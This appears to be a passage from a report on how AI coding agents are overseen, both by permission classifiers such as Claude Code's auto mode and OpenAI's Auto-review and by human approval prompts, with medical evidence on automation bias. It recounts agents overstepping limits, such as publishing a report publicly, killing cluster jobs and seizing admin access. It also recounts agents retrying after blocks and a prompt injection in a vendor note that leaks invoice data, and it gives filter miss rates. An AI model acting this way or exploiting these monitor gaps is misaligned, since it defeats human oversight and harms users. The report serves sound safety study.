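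Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters on this difference in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They wrote scenarios in which the requested operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, an agent may issue a refund while it has an active delegation but not after someone has revoked it. Qwen3Guard, a text filter with a fixed list of harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted operations in the test set and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

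Two models judged all 160 cases correctly when given an authorisation policy. They were the general-purpose Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that applies whatever policy it is given. On 1,215 requests based on public examples of access-control policies, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, but gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. It denied one user access to an expense she had submitted because it missed that submitters can edit expenses and editors can view them.

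The experiment also showed how a filter can seem better than it is. Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model to justify its verdicts in a structured format, and the system blocked all 80 forbidden operations. However, it blocked 58 of them only because the program couldn't read the model's answer, and it let through just ten of the 80 permitted operations. When the software forced the output into a valid format, the system still blocked every forbidden operation in that run but let through 71 permitted ones.

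Another weakness of ordinary tests of action filters is that they record verdicts only on actions the agent requests. If the agent ignores an attacker's instructions, the test doesn't show whether the filter would have blocked the actions they called for. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents filters with requests the agent didn't make. In one task, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment. At each step, the test gives the filter the calls the task needs and some it doesn't, such as redirecting another standing order to a stranger.

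Each unnecessary call has a weight, from 1 for reading the wrong file to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or another party. If a filter blocks nine needless reads but allows one payment to a stranger, it allows 10% of the unnecessary calls but 75% of the weighted harm. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Claude Code's auto mode, and found large differences in how much weighted harm each allowed. Two defences with almost equal scores on this measure differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks completed. The scores also changed when the researchers asked the same questions again.

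### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's permission rules settle many requests before the filter runs. The filter, which Anthropic calls the classifier, is a separate language model. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. The filter receives the user's messages, the agent's requested actions apart from simple lookups, and a file of standing instructions for the project.

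Claude Code's classifier receives neither the agent's own explanations nor the results its tools returned. Anthropic removes them because an agent might produce a persuasive but false justification, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", and a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. But without this information, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the job number came from a search or was made up. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When given only the actions the agent requested, it missed the fewest violations but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

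The classifier checks an action in up to two stages. It first answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking, and most actions pass this stage. If it flags an action, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Under the policy, it compares the action with the block rules, then the exceptions, and then what the user authorised. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised.

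Users can lift many blocks by approving the action, but they have to be specific. To permit a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, the user has to name the branch, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action.

Anthropic says the classifier is designed never to approve data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets somewhere external, even if the user explicitly approves it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add further prohibitions of this kind. However, the classifier can fail to recognise an action as exfiltration and so allow it.

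When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another way. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change either limit. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of three unrelated false alarms in a row is about one in 16 million, and 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 checked actions on average. A session that reaches a limit therefore probably has a systematic problem. Anthropic says the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure.

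An agent may also keep trying to do something it shouldn't, and each attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss. If the classifier missed 17% of attempts independently, an agent that tried three times would succeed at least once in 43% of cases. When an automated run reaches a limit, there is nobody to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such runs, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

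Anthropic describes three incidents in which it says the classifier stopped its own employees' agents:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
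- An agent that needed read-only access to billing data tried to take full administrative control of the account, the case described in the previous section.

In each case the agent then found a safer method or asked the user. These examples, which Anthropic selected, show that the classifier can stop serious mistakes, but not how many similar actions it failed to block.

### How often auto mode errs

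Anthropic published error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on the older Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage has much the same effect as raising a threshold. In the earlier example of a million actions, the first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 violations and raise about 85,000 false alarms. The two stages together would catch 83 and raise about 4,000. Anthropic accepted more missed violations in exchange for far fewer unnecessary blocks.

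The 17% comes from about nine missed actions out of 52. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. But these 52 weren't a random sample, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might be more likely to miss those too.

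In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

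At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 250 checked actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. That would be a nuisance if the agent didn't usually respond by trying something else.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about the project, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo repeated the test with additional attacks that Anthropic never had access to. On these, the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

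The results on the held-out attacks are good evidence that the classifier improved, since Anthropic couldn't have adjusted it to those attacks. The 7% is less informative, because it includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on. It also doesn't describe ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic calls them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Ordinary overeager actions might be harder to classify, because they look like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted. The announcement gives no new false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether the classifier also raises more false alarms now that it catches more attacks.

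### Error rates of other filters

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar filter called Auto-review. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer refused seven. Codex then found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

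Seven refusals are about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. Both figures are legitimate, so a company comparing filters has to check which one it has been given. Neither is a false-positive rate, because some of the refusals may have been correct.

On synthetic tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of prompt-injection cases in the categories OpenAI chose for its headline figure, and 9.8% across all categories. Trębacz and colleagues say the additional misses were mostly cases the reviewer considered too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed. These results don't establish whether Auto-review is better than Anthropic's filter, which missed 17% of overeager actions, because Anthropic's figure comes from 52 real cases rather than synthetic ones.

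A common test does exist for prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against both products. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with auto mode switched off, so the result is almost no evidence of how well Anthropic's filter works. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's filter appears to have prevented roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

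Each check also takes time and computation. Claude Code sends part of the session record to the classifier and waits for an answer before the action runs. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team customers for these checks in August 2026. They still count towards usage for customers on Enterprise plans and those who pay through the API, unless Anthropic's server runs them as part of the session. Exempting file reads and most project edits reduces the number of checks.

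### Why filters make mistakes

Some errors come from the labels. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) combined ten collections of posts that people had labelled. One post labelled unsafe reads "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child". OpenAI's moderation filter and Llama Guard both classified it as safe, and the test counted both as wrong. A filter trained on enough labels like this one would learn to make the same errors.

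Careful labelling reduces label errors but doesn't eliminate them. The three security experts who labelled the scenarios for Jing and colleagues agreed on 186 of 200. Label errors matter most when the measured rate is very small. Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% corresponds to about 40 blocked actions, and if ten of those were unrecognised violations, the true rate would be 0.3%.

A single label, such as "unsafe", can also combine several questions. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) separated offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. On a set of public comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92% of those the original labels counted as unsafe. When asked only about harmful intent, it caught 25% of the comments that had it, but its accuracy was still 92% because such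 comments were rare. The models generally reacted too strongly to rude words in jokes and quotations and missed hostility expressed politely. These numbers are approximate because Zhang and colleagues derived the separate labels from another language model's scores.

Filters also do worse on material that differs from what their developers trained or tested them on. Machlovi and colleagues report that established filters had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.92 on a set of computer-generated hate speech. On posts that people had written and labelled, OpenAI's filter scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74. Unfamiliar language probably explains part of this drop, and bad labels must explain some of it. The researchers' own filter scored 0.89, but they had trained it on other posts from the same collections. Determined adversaries have got past deployed filters, and theory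 gives reasons to expect that they will keep doing so.

Finally, even a well-trained filter may lack the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, which could be only temporary files or the source code and its history. A filter that receives only the command and the user's request gets the same input in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

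Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a destructive tool, each paired with a matching task whose tool is safe. Six existing systems allowed harm in 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks. One was Claude Code's auto mode, but it was tested with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships.

The researchers' alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project before deciding whether to allow it. It records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, then gives a language model a short report. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1% of the safe twins. Claude Code does something similar on a much smaller scale when it checks a project for unsaved work before a command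 that would discard it.

Running the command first works only if the system can undo it. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't recall a message, so it disconnects the isolated copy from the network. A command that needs a reply from an outside server may then fail, and the report can't show what the command would have done with the reply.

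## Human approval of individual actions

The main reason to ask users to approve an agent's actions one at a time is that they already know what they want, whereas a classifier has to infer it. But this knowledge helps only if they can also work out what each action will do, and take the trouble to do so.

### The steps of an approval

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent checking a company's supplier invoices. The user has told it to send the outside auditor the totals but none of the detail. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

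To refuse this request for the right reason, the user has to complete five steps:

| Step | What the reviewer does | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realises that this request needs a decision of its own | A prompt that interrupts her and stands out from earlier ones |
| Understand | Works out what the agent is asking to do | The exact command, file and recipient |
| Predict | Works out what will change if the action runs | The contents of the file or script, the state of the machine and the relevant earlier steps |
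| Compare | Checks that effect against what she approved | Her original instruction, with its limits |
| Decide | Allows the action, refuses it or asks for more information | The cost of either mistake, and whether anyone can undo the action |

Most approval prompts mainly help the user understand the proposed action, and some barely do that. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a prompt that reads "Allow this action?" without context leaves the user essentially guessing.

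Predicting what an action will do is often the hardest step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The user could read the script, but that takes time, and she probably started the agent to save time. In the invoice case, the fact the user needs lies several steps back in the agent's work.

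Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people decide when the prompt contains more of this information. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
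| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the effect could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each version. Even with every relevant fact on the screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also needed about half a minute for each decision, so a hundred requests would take nearly an hour.

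### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a much larger experiment before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

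Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

There were enough testers that chance matters little, and the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 12% to 16%. The design raises more serious doubts. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. Its announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous they looked. Using "clearly dangerous" commands also favours the classifier, because its known weakness is judging whether the user consented. Users know their own intentions, which would help them more with ambiguous requests.

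The testers weren't working on their own projects either, so they had nothing to lose by approving the deletion of a folder, whereas a developer might lose a week's work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made some of them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the later 5% come from different people at different points in their sessions. If the experimenters chose those points at random, the earlier prompts probably caused the fall. The announcement doesn't say whether the points were random. If they weren't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

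The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused every request would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. Still, artificial conditions are unlikely to explain all of the 75-percentage-point gap between the testers and the classifier. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through prompts miss most of the obviously dangerous ones, but weaker evidence about a developer who is carefully checking a change to her own company's database.

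### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for something fully reversible in the user's workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live production database scored 7.

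Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The comparison doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode to work on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Anthropic recommends manual review for such high-stakes changes. If many users work this way, there are more opportunities to damage a production database in manual sessions than in auto mode, however well people review the calls.

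Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have reached a person. A user's broad allow rules still apply in manual mode, while auto mode suspends them. Part of the gap between the two modes may therefore come from badly written rules rather than careless approvals.

The percentages also depend on what else the safety systems flag. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 sessions in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally harmful. The actual bias could favour either mode. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to assign the modes at random and count harm across all sessions.

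### What approval and rejection rates show

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. They may well do so, but an approval rate can't show it, because a user who refuses 3% of requests at random has the same rate as one who refuses exactly the right 3%. If one request in 1,000 were unacceptable, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and a user who approved 97% would be refusing 30 times as many as she should.

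Researchers found the same problem with browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. In a passage quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013), they wrote that either users were ignoring valid warnings or the browser was showing too many invalid ones. But users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing.

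Claude Code's users treat plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes the work before it starts, in roughly the terms the user thinks in, so she can compare it with what she wants without having to predict what a command will do. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for changes. The rejection rate therefore suggests that users read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

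In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they interrupt their agents. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Agents may misunderstand tasks more often than they attempt something destructive, but developers clearly do watch whether the work is on track.

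Approving a plan doesn't replace checking the steps, because the agent can still push an approved fix to the wrong repository.

### Separating ability from strictness

A catch rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because a reviewer can raise it by refusing more often. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell dangerous requests from acceptable ones from her general readiness to refuse. In this theory, each request gives her some impression of danger, and she refuses when that impression exceeds her cut-off. Dangerous requests give a stronger impression on average, but some acceptable requests seem more dangerous than some that really are.

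The measure of ability, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of dangerous requests she refuses, and her false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable requests she refuses. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who can't tell dangerous requests from acceptable ones refuses both equally often and has a *d′* of 0. If she becomes stricter without getting better at telling them apart, both rates rise and *d′* stays the same.

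In the study by Hossain and colleagues, *d′* was about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the fullest prompt. Volunteers who saw more information told the requests apart better, but they also refused more requests of both kinds, so some of the rise in their catch rate came from being stricter.

Anthropic's experiment has no false-alarm rate, but the 3% rejection rate from ordinary use can stand in for one:

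*d′* = *z*(13.6%) − *z*(3%) = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

The *d′* of 0.8 is only illustrative, because it combines the testers' catches with refusals by other people doing different work, and some of those refusals were surely correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, *d′* would be 1.2, and with 10% it would be 0.2. If 0.8 is roughly right, stricter reviewing alone can't solve the problem, because a reviewer with that ability would have to refuse nearly 70% of acceptable requests to catch 90% of the dangerous ones.

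The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret because it could have happened in two ways. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, *d′* fell from 0.9 to 0.2, which means that testers almost stopped telling acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. If the false-alarm rate also fell, say to 0.5%, *d′* stayed at 0.9 and testers had only become more lenient. More informative prompts might help testers tell requests apart, but lenient testers would need a reason to refuse more often. Anthropic could show which happened by publishing how often testers refused ordinary prompts as the session went on.

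### Approval fatigue and habituation

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity named it a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation.

Years earlier, research on security warnings had described part of the mechanism: habituation, the weakening of attention through repeated exposure. Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed people repeated warnings in a brain scanner and found that activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply. They concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works rather than laziness or carelessness. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop after only the second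 exposure.

Habituation also changes people's behaviour. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings substantially less often over time. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. Varying the appearance of an agent's approval requests might help users notice them, but it wouldn't help users predict what a command like `python3 setup.py` does.

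Developers report a similar decline with agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 77% said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, and people may overstate their diligence.

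Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, which could partly explain this gap, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

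Fatigue can explain only part of Anthropic's result, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They may already have been used to approval prompts from their ordinary work. If not, most of the misses had another cause, and a shorter session wouldn't have prevented them.

The usual remedy for frequent approval prompts is to ask people less often. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they often force users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review with little transparency or control. Microsoft has argued that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

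*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people decide better when they receive fewer requests. Each of the 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

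Participants who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8. For a second group, a model had already approved eight necessary actions, leaving participants with ten requests, seven of which should have been refused by the study's standard. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the first group.

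A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then received an average of about 11 approval requests each, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among participants who decided on every action. Yan attributes the weak protection to the "ask" rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already at work. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone.

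Not every approval in the experiment was a mistake. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. Many people would be glad of such a call, and the user authorises it by saying yes. Only 21% allowed the public post about travelling. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to test how people respond after weeks of prompts, and unrequested actions were far more common than they are likely to be in practice. Still, participants approved many actions they had not requested, even when the approval requests were few and in plain language.

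## Why human reviewers miss errors

Approval fatigue is one of several reasons reviewers miss errors. Much of the evidence on the other causes comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a reviewer's answer with a confirmed diagnosis. The causes need different remedies. For example, a break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't change her prejudices.

### Acting on wrong advice

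Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss problems the machine didn't flag. Researchers first described it in aviation. One likely mechanism is that a suggestion gives the reviewer a starting point, so she looks for evidence that fits it and stops once she has found some. Accepting a suggestion also takes less effort than working out an answer. When a system is nearly always right, a reviewer who accepts everything is nearly always right too, and she gets no warning when the system is wrong.

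In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

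| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. Part of the difference may come from right suggestions raising accuracy.

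If those rates apply to the 40 test images, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly overall and the very experienced about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%. On this estimate, review by inexperienced radiologists made the results worse, and review by very experienced ones hardly improved them.

The experiment was artificial in several ways. The researchers had made up the suggestions, no patient depended on the ratings, and the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't measure the effect in routine screening. The effect could be smaller in practice, because radiologists may take more care with real patients. It could also be larger, because radiologists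 have less reason to become suspicious of a system that rarely makes errors.

Wrong advice can mislead even people who have been taught to question it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

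Mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. Three physicians scored the participants without knowing which advice each had received. The lower figure covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the other three, accuracy on those was about 62%.

Every physician in the trial had taken the training, so the result doesn't show whether it helped. The result also doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, because both groups had access to the AI.

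Part of automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Training reviewers to distrust machines in particular may therefore address only part of the problem.

Some experts are not swayed by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. For scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

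### Missing what the system did not flag

An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to Sánchez, they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

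AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed the readers looking less often and for less time at the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, which may explain why they missed these errors. False alarms did much less damage. The readers still recognised healthy cases well when the AI had wrongly flagged them, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

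An experienced reader can inspect a spot the AI has flagged in an image and dismiss the flag if it is wrong. But no flag marks what the AI missed, so to find it she has to search the whole image as carefully as she would without help, and the AI is often used to save her that work.

The equivalent for an AI agent is an unapproved action that a learned filter did not flag. A person who reads a session record with the filter's warnings marked may skim everything between them. The mammography study suggests that a reviewer's catch rate on the filter's misses can be much lower than her catch rate when she works alone. The study is too small to predict how much she would miss, and it was designed to include far more AI errors than a reader would normally see.

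### Evidence from routine care

AI support can still improve results overall. MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. A smaller eye-tracking study, announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), also found that AI made radiologists more accurate.

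These studies measured how well people and AI perform together, whereas oversight depends on how often people correct the AI. A good tool can improve their combined performance even if its users correct almost none of its mistakes.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this.

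A trial of a referral chatbot in two Chinese hospitals found no sign that doctors copied the AI's conclusions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without using the chatbot first. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history, then produced a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. A statistical classifier could barely tell the specialists' notes on the two groups apart, though the notes should have differed if specialists had adopted the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

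Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's output. It is good evidence that the chatbot didn't change their decisions much on average, but much weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. Copying would change the notes only where the chatbot reached a conclusion the doctor wouldn't have reached alone. If a doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis for two patients in 100, the overall pattern would hardly change.

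The doctors also had an advantage over many overseers because they could question the patient themselves. They spent about 15 seconds on the chatbot's report and then about three minutes with the patient. Someone reviewing an agent's request to run a script often has only what the agent and its software show on the screen.

### Declining vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s for Britain's Royal Air Force, which was worried that radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They watched for two hours and missed noticeably more of these double jumps after the first half hour.

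Psychologists disagree about why attention lapses. Some argue that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, so people need rest. Others think attention wanders because the task is dull, in which case a more engaging task might help as much as a break.

Sánchez notes that doctors' vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Few studies have directly measured the attention of people who supervise AI agents for hours at a time, so how quickly it declines is uncertain. The risk of inattention is probably greatest when a reviewer only monitors the system and can interrupt it. An approval request at least requires a response, but a reviewer watching a log has nothing to do until something goes wrong. An employer also can't easily tell whether the reviewer is watching carefully or daydreaming, because neither leaves a trace.

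### Rare targets

Even a rested person is more likely to miss something that seldom appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for target objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did.

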